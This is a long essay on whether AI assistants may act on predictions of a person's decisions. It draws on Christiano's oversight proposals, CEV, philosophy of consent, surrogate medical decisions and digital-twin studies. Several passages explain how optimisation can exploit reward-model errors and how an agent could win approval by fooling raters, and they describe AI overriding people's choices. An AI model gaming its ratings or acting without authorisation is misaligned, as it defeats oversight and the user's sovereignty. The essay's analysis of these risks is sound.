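Dana's household assistant, by contrast, makes perhaps 100 decisions a day, so at the lowest rate in the table it would consult her only about once every three years. Christiano suggests that similar systems could share their data, which works well if they all have the same supervisor. But other households' answers are weaker evidence about what Dana wants.

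Random reviews also give little protection against a single disastrous decision. The chance that Dana will be asked about it is one in 100,000, and even then the system may act before getting an answer.

Christiano replies that a capable system can learn from other evidence about a person. If he hears someone ask for care with some boxes, he expects them to object to any plan that involves dropping the boxes, without needing to see one dropped. Similarly, a system that has read about court orders could predict Dana's objection to buying a frozen asset. The worst mistakes may be among the easiest to avoid. In *Act based agents*, he says that even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed.

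This view is persuasive when nearly everyone would give the same answer. It is less persuasive when the answer depends on the person, as it does for whether Dana would buy shares in a company that tests cosmetics on animals. If this question comes up ten times a day, the system may go decades without direct evidence of her view, and general knowledge of people won't reveal what she thinks.

The system could instead consult Dana about the cases where its prediction is least certain. Dai considered a similar proposal, in which an AI consults people when it expects to learn a lot from their answer, and was unsure whether this was better than random selection. If the system recognised frozen assets as unfamiliar, it might ask Dana about one on the first day.

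But the system can be uncertain about Dana's answer and still have no reason to ask. If she is choosing between two identical options, for example, her choice is unpredictable, but the system would learn nothing from it. Ordinary neural networks have no obvious way to measure how much the system would learn from an answer, so it would have to estimate this. And where it is confident but wrong, it would never choose to ask.

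Dana can combine the two methods. If she has time for 20 reviews a day, she could pick ten cases at random and let the system choose the other ten. The system's choices would help it learn about unusual cases, but she should estimate its overall accuracy only from the random ones, because the others were chosen for being unusual.

### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano applies the same idea to ratings. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with an agent that pursues its own goal. Arthur may still make long-term plans, but only because Hugh would approve of the actions involved.

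Christiano gives an example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and it didn't work very well. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he would use and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model to decide when to use each method and when to ask him for more examples.

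If Arthur only predicted which action Hugh would most likely call best, it could take terrible risks. Suppose Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Christiano suggests Hugh should penalise excessive caution only slightly. If Hugh rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour.

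Approval also gives Arthur a reason to accept correction, whereas a confident robot in the off-switch game had none. Christiano recommends that Hugh sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur would then ask because Hugh would approve of asking, whether or not it expected to learn anything, so it should also ask when it wrongly believes it knows the answer. But this protection fails if Arthur mispredicts when Hugh would approve of asking.

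Another difficulty is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Hugh. In a chess game, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano hopes to reduce this limit by predicting what Hugh would decide if he thought for longer, used powerful computers and assistants, or rated the small steps by which Arthur searches for a move. The open problems listed in *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's summary of his research grant, include how to avoid harm from wrong predictions and how to let people oversee work that is too complex for them to reason about unaided.

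Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, finds the basic idea promising but doubts that IDA, Christiano's set of methods for building such agents, would work. A useful AI might consider billions or trillions of plans, far too many for people to inspect, so a learned substitute for the person would have to judge them. If the AI is inventing a new technology, this substitute may also have to judge plans written in terms the person has never heard of.

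Byrnes thinks that people sometimes rely on imagined approval in a similar way. For example, Alex, who admires Hugh and takes pride in honesty, would not want to win Hugh's praise by deceiving him, because Alex imagines that Hugh would be appalled by the plan. A commenter objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it departs from what is good. Consulting the real person would help, at least where that person's judgment is better than the imagined version's.

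### Reward models as predicted judgments

Developers of language models already use predicted judgments on a large scale. They ask people to rate a model's answers, or to choose the better of two, and train another neural network, called a reward model, to predict these judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People read only a small share of the answers produced during training, and the reward model predicts how they would have judged the rest.

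This resembles the human in the counterfactual loop, but the coin's guarantee may be missing. If developers collect all the ratings before training the language model, training changes its answers, so the rated answers are no longer a fair sample of what it produces. Training also moves the model towards answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the answers a model might give contains impressive but invented references. A careful person would rate these answers as terrible, but the reward model scores them above every good answer. It scores all other answers correctly, so it is right on 99.99% of a random sample. If the system generates many answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score, it will return an answer with invented references whenever it generates one.

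| Answers compared for each question | Chance of choosing a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

Training a language model can exploit errors in the same way as a search through a list, though it is not literally such a search. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on the answers that strong optimisation finds.

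Christiano's coin would help because it samples answers that the system has actually given. If the system compares 10,000 answers each time, about 63% of the sampled ones would be bad, and careful reviewers would soon notice. But if only 0.001% of answers are reviewed, the first review would come after 100,000 answers on average, and about 63,000 of those would be bad. Developers can probably recover from this if the product is a chatbot, but not if each mistake is an irreversible action.

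Reviews don't help when the reviewers are fooled too. If people never look up the references, even a perfect reward model will predict high ratings for invented ones. Christiano recognises that an agent seeking Hugh's approval might find actions that Hugh rates highly only because he doesn't understand them. He suggests requiring approval for Arthur's internal decisions as well, so that Arthur would look for such mistakes only if Hugh would approve of the search. But Hugh might also misunderstand the steps of the search and misjudge them.

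Christiano still expects approval-directed agents to fail less badly than agents with the wrong goal. For example, if the person rating an agent's actions is apathetic and careless, the agent will do careless work, but it won't aggressively pursue a distorted version of that person's values. This seems right for small errors in the ratings. A thorough search for the highest-rated action is more dangerous, since it can find a rare error in the ratings and lead the system to act on it routinely.

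### Decisions that nobody will ever make

Christiano's supervisor might spend an hour or a week on a case. Some other proposals would have an AI act on what people would decide if they had far more knowledge and time.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does not seem helpful. Fred wants box B in the sense that Yudkowsky calls "volition". Yudkowsky proposes that a powerful AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, which is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

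He describes each prediction by its distance from the person's actual decision, which he calls "ground zero". The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the result once someone explained it, as Fred would about the box. It is long if the person could not understand the result at all. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should be. Fred would need years of education to answer, and he might write different code depending on how those years went, so there may be no single answer to predict.

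Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread", and would have the AI leave options open until people make up their own minds. If an early version found people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, he thinks it should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He would also require much stronger evidence for acting on a distant prediction than for heeding a warning. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

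In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for describing what is good by describing how to find out. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal, researchers would make a mathematical model of one human brain and specify an environment in which the modelled brain would reflect on the good for centuries. The AI's goal would be whatever utility function the modelled brain came up with.

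Christiano's proposal defines the goal without anyone having to compute it, much as we can define the number of primes below 2^(2^100) without counting them. Mathematicians have a theorem about how common primes are and can check it against long lists of primes, but nobody has a similar theorem about how people's values change over centuries of thought, or even one example to check it against. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, and claimed only that the goal would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

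In *Approval directed agents*, he warns that someone who thought for a very long time might care less about the real world or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He therefore prefers to predict what a person would say after a few hours at their desk under normal conditions. Dana can spend a few hours on a case when the coin comes up heads, and patient researchers could check some predictions about a year of thought. But Dana can't think for centuries, so the AI could never compare its prediction of that answer with a real one. Dai raises the related worry that an approximate prediction of a person might instead predict something human-like with values that aren't human.

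An AI could still explain its conclusion to Dana and see whether she agrees. Yudkowsky recommends this standard for people who help each other, and says that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. He does not think this standard is enough for a very powerful AI, since granting Fred a disastrous wish merely because he insisted would not help him. But if an AI overruled Dana because of what she would supposedly think after centuries of reflection, it would replace her actual decision with one that nobody could check.

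## The view that some decisions count only if people make them

Under Christiano's scheme, an assistant that always predicted Dana's decisions correctly could act without asking her nearly all the time, and could even invite her estranged brother. On the opposing view, some decisions count only if a person actually makes them, so even a perfect prediction cannot replace them.

### Three reasons to want a choice

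In *The Significance of Choice*, lectures he gave in 1986, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks why people want outcomes to depend on their choices. One reason is that choosing usually gets them what they want. Scanlon orders his own food in a restaurant because his response to the menu is a good guide to what he will enjoy. He calls this the predictive value of choice, and it varies with the circumstances. His order is a worse guide if he is drunk or eager to show off his French. If the food is unfamiliar and his friends know it well, he may enjoy the meal more if one of them orders for him.

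Choices can also express something about the chooser, which Scanlon calls their demonstrative value. He wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would probably pick a better one. Choosing it himself shows that he gave it time and remembered what she likes.

Finally, choice has symbolic value. When adults normally make a decision for themselves, taking it away from one of them suggests that this person cannot make it well. Scanlon might therefore order his own dinner, even if he enjoys it less, to avoid showing how little he knows about food.

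Perfect prediction fully replaces only the predictive value of choosing. Suppose Dana's mother is turning seventy, and the assistant buys exactly the present that Dana would have chosen after an evening's thought. Dana saves an evening, and the present still reflects her taste, since the assistant has modelled it correctly. But the present doesn't show that she spent an evening thinking about her mother, because she didn't. Accuracy doesn't preserve the symbolic value either. If Dana's family gave the assistant this job because they think she is hopeless at presents, she can resent their decision however well the assistant chooses.

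But people sometimes have good reason not to make a decision themselves. Scanlon would rather not choose between a friend and a stranger for a job, because the result would seem to show what he thinks of their merits or how loyal he is. People also disagree about which choices matter. Some consider a seat belt rule a serious loss of freedom, while Scanlon considers the loss trivial. Rules for everyone can't follow each person's view, so he thinks moral argument has to use rough standard values for choices. By those standards, choosing whom you live with matters a great deal, and choosing what other people eat matters much less. An assistant could start from similar defaults and let Dana change them.

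### What people will give up to keep a decision

People who insist on making a decision may simply expect to decide better than anyone else, so it is hard to tell whether they also value deciding for its own sake. The economists Bartling, Fehr and Herz designed an experiment in 2014 to distinguish these motives. Subjects could keep a decision that affected their own earnings and a partner's, or hand it over to the partner. The same subjects later put a value on the gambles that keeping the decision and handing it over had amounted to, with no right to decide at stake.

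For example, suppose keeping control gives a subject a gamble she values at £10, and delegating gives her one she values at £12. If she keeps control anyway, she gives up £2, and neither the money nor her attitude to risk can explain her choice. Bartling and colleagues found that subjects typically gave up some expected earnings in this way.

The result supports Scanlon's claim that the value of choice is not always instrumental. It applies less well to machines, because the partners in the experiment had interests of their own. Subjects may have been paying to keep another person from deciding for them, and they might not be as reluctant to leave a decision to an assistant with nothing to gain.

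### Consent that nobody gave

Dana's neighbour may drive her car if she lends it to him, but if he takes it without asking and says she would have agreed, she can reply that she didn't. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this kind of objection to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice as ones that people would agree to under fair conditions. Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is not even a weak contract, because it is not a contract at all. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, applies the same objection to hypothetical consent. Consent is a power that has an effect only when someone uses it.

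Enoch considers a second objection, that hypothetical consent is superfluous. For example, an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion, and she would agree to it because she wants to live. It seems that the doctor can then treat her simply because she wants to live, and that her hypothetical consent adds nothing.

Enoch answers by comparing two other unconscious patients who would refuse the transfusion if they were awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith is central to her identity. The other is afraid of needles and would be glad to lose the fear. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the second patient, and that treating the first is at least more troubling. The doctor can agree without seeing any merit in Christian Science. A Jehovah's Witness would refuse for different reasons, but the doctor would have the same reason to hesitate, which is that the refusal comes from the patient's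 own deep commitments. The doctor's reasons therefore differ from the patient's, and what she would have said is not superfluous.

This still leaves Dworkin's objection, which Enoch addresses by separating two things that people want from autonomy. He calls them nonalienation, which means living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means having the last word. Suppose his daughter worries about his health and won't pass him the salt. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but it is his dinner, and if he insists, the decision is his. She can't justify refusing by saying that he would decide differently under better conditions. Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect against alienation just as well as actual consent, but it doesn't protect sovereignty. Enoch adds that a dictatorship would still be a dictatorship even if its laws matched everybody's deepest commitments.

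A predicted decision is hypothetical consent with better evidence, so Enoch's distinction applies to it. If the assistant knows that Dana is a vegetarian on principle, it respects her by ordering a meat-free meal, even without asking her. But when a decision is hers to make, predicting it more accurately doesn't give the assistant any more authority to make it for her.

Enoch gives clear examples of such matters, the clearest being sex, but he gives no general test for them. His salt example suggests part of a test, since he is surest that his daughter wrongs him once he has insisted. In small matters, perhaps the assistant may go by its prediction until Dana says she wants to decide. Under that rule, it could keep buying her washing-up liquid without asking, but it would have to stop as soon as she objected, even if it correctly predicted that she would go on choosing the same brand.

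### Preferences that form in the choosing

Predicting someone's preference also assumes that they have one before anyone asks. Slovic's claim that people often construct a preference when asked for it grew out of experiments he and Sarah Lichtenstein began publishing in the early 1970s. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. For example, one might give a 90% chance of £4 and the other a 10% chance of £40. Many people said they would rather play the safer gamble, but then put a higher price on the riskier one.

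An observer who saw only these people's choices would conclude that they preferred the safer gamble, while one who saw only their prices would conclude the opposite. If both ways of asking are fair, these people may have had no preference before they were asked. On the strongest form of this argument, an AI can't know what Dana wants before she has considered it, because her preference doesn't exist yet.

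Constructed answers can still be predictable. Lichtenstein and Slovic expected the reversals before they ran the experiment, and an AI could predict both which gamble Dana would pick and what price she would set. But the AI has to act on one of these answers, and by choosing which question to predict, it makes the decision itself. If Dana chooses, she at least has a decision she can stand by afterwards.

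The argument is weak for preferences that stay the same however anyone asks about them, such as not wanting to be in pain, but much stronger for choices that people have never thought about. Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *PreCare*, observed consultations in Taiwan at which patients decide which life-sustaining treatments they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. The professionals told the researchers that most patients had not thought about the end of their own lives before. One patient said nothing throughout the consultation and signed up for every treatment. Shocked relatives kept asking questions until they learned that the patient wanted to die with dignity, and the patient then signed a new form.

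It is hard to know whether the relatives uncovered this wish or helped to create it. An AI trained to predict the first form would have been wrong about the second. To predict the second, it would have had to anticipate a conversation that nearly didn't happen.

### When a patient cannot answer

Medicine has dealt with predicted decisions for decades, because somebody has to choose treatment when the patient can't. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the order of priority that many Western countries follow. If the patient has left written instructions, doctors follow them. If not, a surrogate, usually a close relative, should decide as the patient would have decided, a rule ethicists call substituted judgment. The surrogate should go by the patient's best interests only when little is known about the patient's wishes. Most people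 leave no instructions, and those that exist often don't address the choice that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. The accuracy of a prediction is relevant only to the question, not to the moral claim.

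#### How well relatives predict

An unconscious patient can't confirm a surrogate's prediction, so researchers describe an imaginary illness to someone who can still answer, record that person's choices, and ask the surrogate to guess them. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

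Talking with the patient beforehand about their wishes didn't significantly help surrogates either. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such discussions seem only to make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

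Even a high accuracy rate can mean very little. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered four choices that might follow a stroke, and the surrogates predicted the patient's answer 76.5% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often someone would have been right by always giving the most common answer, whoever the patient was.

| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates right | Most common answer right |
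|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Joining a standard trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |
| Joining an adaptive trial, or the drug | 49% | 58% |

Researchers correct for chance agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Nearly everyone in the first scenario wanted the drug, so patients and surrogates would have agreed 95.1% of the time by chance. They agreed 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of (96 − 95.1) ÷ (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. In the last scenario, kappa was −0.02. These surrogates knew what most people would want after a stroke, but very little about how the person they were speaking for might differ.

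#### Predictors built from surveys and messages

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, based on the idea that surveys can show what most people want. Researchers would ask large numbers of people what treatment they would choose in various situations, and record their age, religion, education and other characteristics. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* reports Rid and Wendler's claim that for an average person, such a model would be at least as accurate as surrogates. The stroke study makes this plausible, but the claim is a forecast from survey evidence, not a result from hospitals that have used a predictor.

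A newer proposal would train a language model on one patient's messages, posts and records to predict what that patient would choose. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that these personalised predictors are unnecessary if the patient's messages show what she would want, because her family can read them with more context than the model keeps. If the messages don't show this, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want.

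Marchegiani's dilemma overlooks evidence that is too weak to notice piece by piece but can be strong together. Suppose a patient made ten remarks over the years, each 1.3 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse a ventilator as from someone who would accept one. No family would think any one of them worth mentioning to a doctor, but together they multiply the odds of refusal by about 14 if they are independent, which remarks from one person seldom are. Marchegiani is right, though, that you can't tell from a fluent answer whether it rests on the patient's own words or on other people's. A predictor that showed the family the remarks it had relied on would partly address this worry.

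#### An agent trained by its own patients

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to build an agent that people could train as their own proxy. Fifteen people aged 40 or over told it which activities and goals of care mattered to them, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then imagined themselves in five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they decided whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart, and only then saw what the agent recommended and why. Their comments went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

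The participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of the 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of these, they had chosen the opposite before they saw its recommendation. The agent matched their original choices in only 56 cases, or about 75%. Guessing the group's majority choice in each situation would have matched 53. With so few people, this small difference is little evidence that the agent's recommendations reflected each person's own values.

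The nine changes of mind fit the argument from construction. Unlike an unconscious patient, those participants could argue with the agent. They may have found its reasons better than their own, or they may have had no firm view and adopted the agent's. In either case, when people agree after hearing the agent's argument, their agreement is poor evidence that the agent had predicted what they wanted.

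AI can also help people decide while they still can. Hsu and colleagues built a website with assistants that interview users about their values, answer medical questions and go through the consequences of each option. Twelve people compared it with a version without the assistants, and they explored their values more and felt more confident in their decisions with the assistants. The test was small and did not show whether the decisions would last, but people who use the website still make the decision themselves.

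#### Objections to predicting for patients

Ahmad (2025) reports in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that nobody had yet deployed AI surrogates in clinics, because of their ethical and technical limitations. One objection is that a patient's autonomy requires her own decision, which no predictor can supply. But a relative can't supply it either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* describes substituted judgment as a way to respect the patient's former autonomy by basing the decision on values she held when she could still decide. It also points out that many of these choices have no medically superior option, so doctors can't choose on medical grounds alone and have to consider what she valued.

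A second objection is to predicting a patient's choice from evidence about groups. Suppose 80% of people with a patient's age, faith and schooling would refuse a ventilator. A predictor that uses only these facts will recommend refusal for all of them, including the 20% who would accept. Even when its recommendation is right, it isn't based on what the patient herself believes, so it protects her from alienation only by luck. Ahmad mentions that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on such records could treat a group's experience of bad treatment as evidence of what one of its members wants.

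The usual reply is that somebody has to decide, and that following the choice 80% of similar patients would make gives more patients what they would have chosen than following a relative who is right 68% of the time. This argument is persuasive when there is no better evidence about the patient. It gives doctors no reason to prefer the statistic to a clear statement the patient once made, and it supports basing predictions on survey answers about people's values, rather than on their race, wherever possible.

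Ahmad also argues that wrongly letting a patient die is worse than wrongly trying to resuscitate her, because doctors or her family can later review a decision to resuscitate but not a decision to let her die. Designers can allow for this by requiring more certainty before doctors act on a predicted refusal. If a hospital considers the first mistake nine times as bad as the second, it should act on the prediction only when the estimated probability of refusal is above 90%.

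The patient may also have changed. Ahmad warns of a "frozen self", in which the system presents old values as current ones. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Relatives and written instructions have the same weakness, so this is a reason to doubt every substitute and to ask patients again while they can answer.

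#### Why incapacity makes a difference

These replies depend on the patient's inability to answer. Nobody can ask an unconscious woman, so a prediction doesn't override any decision of hers. The alternatives are a relative's guess or a doctor's opinion, and the standard to beat is 68%. Enoch reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He holds that when a patient is unconscious, her sovereignty no longer matters in the same way, but her deep commitments matter as much as before, and hypothetical consent can still respect them.

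Dana, however, can answer. If the assistant acts on its prediction about her brother, it replaces a decision she could have made in a minute.

It also matters whether the decision can wait. If a patient will probably wake up tomorrow and the treatment will work just as well then, her doctors should wait and ask her. But if a pipe bursts in Dana's kitchen while she is on a long flight, the assistant should call a plumber, because she can't be reached for the next few hours, just like an unconscious patient.

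### Are people right about their values by definition?

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind gave a different reason for keeping people involved. In *Human AI Complementarity*, they claimed that people are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. They thought AI might get very good at predicting what people want, but was unlikely to work this out in completely new situations without consulting anyone.

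Charlie Steiner objected that people are inconsistent and that their conclusions can depend on what they happen to have been reading. He also argued that a committee of people reviewing an AI's proposals is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict what the committee would decide, and the committee wouldn't need to meet if the prediction were accurate.

Bridgers, replying for the group, said they had meant that nothing counts as a human value unless people hold it, not that people are always good at describing their values. On this view, an action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, can't be in line with human values. She also asked how anyone could check that Steiner's AI was predicting the committee correctly without some human input.

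The definition seems right, but human values can be the standard that a prediction has to meet without people making every decision. Dana, for example, is the authority on whether she finds a joke funny, but a friend can still know that she will laugh. Bridgers and colleagues accept something close to this. They agree that people could contribute less once tests had shown that the AI was accurate, though they would keep checking because values change. Their position is closer to Christiano's random consultations than to the view that some decisions count only if people make them.

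Steiner's argument doesn't refute that view either. An accurate prediction of the committee's answer is enough if the committee's only job is to find the right answer. But if the committee exists because the people affected are entitled to approve or refuse, predicting that it would approve doesn't mean that anyone has approved.

### Choosing to delegate

The main answer to this view is that people often don't want to decide, and that choosing not to decide is also a choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* that people may hand over a decision because they are busy, know too little or would rather not be responsible for it. Forcing them to decide in the name of their autonomy overrides their choice to hand it over. Scanlon allows for this too, since he counts the choice of whether to have a choice among the things people can value.

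If Dana tells her assistant to take care of the groceries, she makes one decision herself and so authorises hundreds of predicted ones. She still has the final say because she chose to delegate and can take the job back. This answers most of the objection from sovereignty, and it explains why it seems harmless for the assistant to order washing-up liquid by predicting what she would decide.

But Dana has to give this authority herself. If the assistant began answering her letters because it predicted that she would delegate them, it would again be relying on consent she hadn't given. A prediction that she would like to delegate is a good reason to suggest it to her.

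She also has to know what she is agreeing to. In Scanlon's *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, someone rushing to meet a deadline clicks "Agree" on a page of terms without reading them, and only later starts to wonder about it. A user who accepted an assistant's terms this way would have given very little of the authorisation needed to answer Enoch's objection. Scanlon argued in his earlier lectures that people can reasonably demand to make their choices under reasonably favourable conditions, which a user interrupted by a pop-up during an urgent task does not have.

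A useful authorisation would state which decisions it covers and how much can depend on them. If Dana tells the assistant to "take care of the groceries", that doesn't cover her sister's wedding cake, and she might set a limit of £100 on any one order. The authorisation would also state what the assistant should predict. Dana might grab different things from the shelf when she is hungry than she would put on a list on Sunday, and if nobody tells the assistant which to predict, it makes that choice for her. She also needs to be able to tell it to leave her private messages alone, or to check with her whenever it is less than 95% sure. Finally, she needs a record of what it has done, since she can't withdraw her permission because of decisions she never hears about.

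Dana can't delegate everything to the assistant. She can let it accept an invitation for her, but she can't authorize it to accept one for her brother. She can let it choose presents for her mother, though her mother will then learn less about Dana from them. If it sent her brother a message of forgiveness under a general instruction to handle family matters, he still wouldn't know whether Dana had forgiven him.

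Authority meant to last after Dana loses capacity needs special care, because by then she can't withdraw it. Sim and colleagues describe one legal arrangement of this kind, the lasting power of attorney, under which a person names a proxy whose powers begin only when she can no longer decide. A patient could authorise a preference predictor in a similar way, and doctors who used it would then be following a decision she had made.

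She would also have to specify whether the predictor's answer or her family's takes priority when they differ. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a common theme was that the surrogate, not the patient's preferences, should determine the treatment. The other five would not use a predictor, because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient.

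## How accurately AI predicts an individual's decisions

A patient who authorises a preference predictor, or a user who leaves her shopping to an assistant, relies on it to predict her own choices, not just those of people like her. If it predicts them badly, its predictions are poor substitutes for her decisions, whatever one thinks about consent or sovereignty. Christiano's scheme and most kinds of delegation depend on accurate predictions, though accuracy would not settle those ethical questions.

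Most of the evidence comes from digital twins. A digital twin is a language model that receives data about one person and answers new questions as that person would. Researchers ask the person the same questions and compare the answers.

### How to score a prediction

The simplest score is accuracy on a scale, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the largest possible error. If Dana answers 5 on a 7-point scale and her twin answers 6, the error is 1 out of a possible 6, so the twin's accuracy is about 0.83.

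A high score doesn't always show that a predictor can tell people apart. Suppose everybody in a survey answers 4, 5 or 6. Someone who guesses 5 every time never scores below 0.83, and averages 0.89 if the three answers are equally common. But they would make the same guess for Dana and her neighbour even if the two answered differently. The high scores of the stroke patients' relatives had the same weakness.

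Correlation measures whether people with higher predicted answers actually gave higher answers. It is 1 if the predictions line up perfectly with the answers and about 0 if they are unrelated. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.2 means the twins' predictions correctly identify which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A correlation of 0.6 raises this to about 70%.

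The correlation between predictions and people's answers can improve even when accuracy does not. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A prediction of 3 for both is off by 1 for each person. Predictions of 3 and 5 are also off by 1 for each, but they correctly show which person feels less in control.

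Researchers also divide a twin's accuracy by how often people repeat their own answers, because people often answer differently when asked again. But always guessing the most common answer can also get a high ratio. An AI can even predict people more accurately than they repeat themselves. For example, Dana orders takeaway on 80% of evenings. If her evenings are independent, any two of them match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, while an assistant that always predicts takeaway is right 80% of the time.

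### Opinions and personality

Digital twins do best at predicting opinions and personality. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that twins built from interviews reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. Park, Zou and colleagues describe the research behind this figure in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and they repeated the research in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

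Researchers built an AI interviewer that talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview. To make a digital twin of a participant, the researchers gave a language model the person's interview, survey answers or both, but left out the answers it had to predict.

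The table shows the results for 150 survey questions. The last column scores each method on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 100% is people's consistency with their own answers.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers right | Progress from the common guess to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
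| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The newer model's interview-based twins score 87% on the measure behind the 85% figure. But always guessing the most common answer would score 75%, so the headline figure overstates how well the twins predict individuals' answers. Their predictions still clearly draw on some information about each individual, which comes from what people have said about themselves. Age, sex, race and similar facts helped very little.

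Some of these predictions required little insight. In their interviews, participants directly stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four more in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Park and colleagues had already removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script. A shorter interview might work nearly as well, since accuracy fell only to 67.1% when they removed a random 80% of each transcript.

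On the personality test, guessing the average score for every person was off by 0.65 points on a 5-point scale. The twins with the most data were off by 0.47, and when people retook the test, their scores differed from their earlier ones by 0.30. These twins therefore closed about half the gap between guessing the average and matching people's own consistency. Twins given only demographic facts did no better than guessing the average.

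Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analysis before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

Useful twins don't seem to require specially designed interviews. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built theirs from a German household survey that has run for 41 years and covers topics such as work, family and spending. They compared three openly available models and several ways of presenting the data, and scored over 2.1 million answers for 500 people and 183 questions the twins had not seen. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation was 0.59.

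More information about a person helped, with diminishing returns. When all the data was available, the models were more accurate with a record of the person's actual answers than with a written summary. Having the models reason before they answered improved the correlation but not the accuracy. An assistant that already holds years of records about Dana might therefore predict many ordinary facts and opinions without interviewing her. But the twins answered questions from the same kind of survey that had supplied their data, which probably made the task easier.

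### When the questions are new

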